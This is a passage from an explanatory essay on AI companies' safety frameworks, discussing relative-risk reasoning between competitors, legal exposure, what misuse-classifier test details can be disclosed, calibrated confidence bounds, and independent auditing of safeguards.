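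The Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored also give each company discretion to take its competitors' safeguards into account. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would add little risk if another developer had already released an equally dangerous model with weaker protection. This can be correct for a single release, but if every company reasons this way, standards can fall across the industry without any company deciding that the total risk is acceptable. A fixed limit on absolute risk, like the one in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, would at least make it clear when that had happened.

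Detailed promises can also expose a company to legal claims. Stelling and colleagues reply that this exposure is part of the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide.

The case for confidentiality is strongest for details that would help attackers or competitors, such as the prompts, the successful attacks and the design of the classifier. The AI Security Institute accepts that some details are commercially sensitive and that a developer needn't share all of them with everyone involved. Sample sizes, failure counts and confidence bounds are of little use to an attacker trying to defeat a filter, and Kaur argues that reporting calibrated bounds requires nothing a company doesn't already have. A company might still worry that a wide interval would look bad next to a competitor's percentage reported without one, which is a reason to require intervals from everyone.

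Outsiders with confidential access can check the rest. Bowen and colleagues want government institutes to test models, under strict security, before companies add safeguards. Kaur wants independent evaluators to judge whether a test was large and representative enough for the claim it is meant to support. An auditor who had seen the sealed plan and the full results could publicly confirm that a filter met limits its developer had set before the test, without revealing any prompts. Few companies have committed to such checks. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment, only OpenAI and G42 described outside verification of their safeguards against misuse, and both left it optional.
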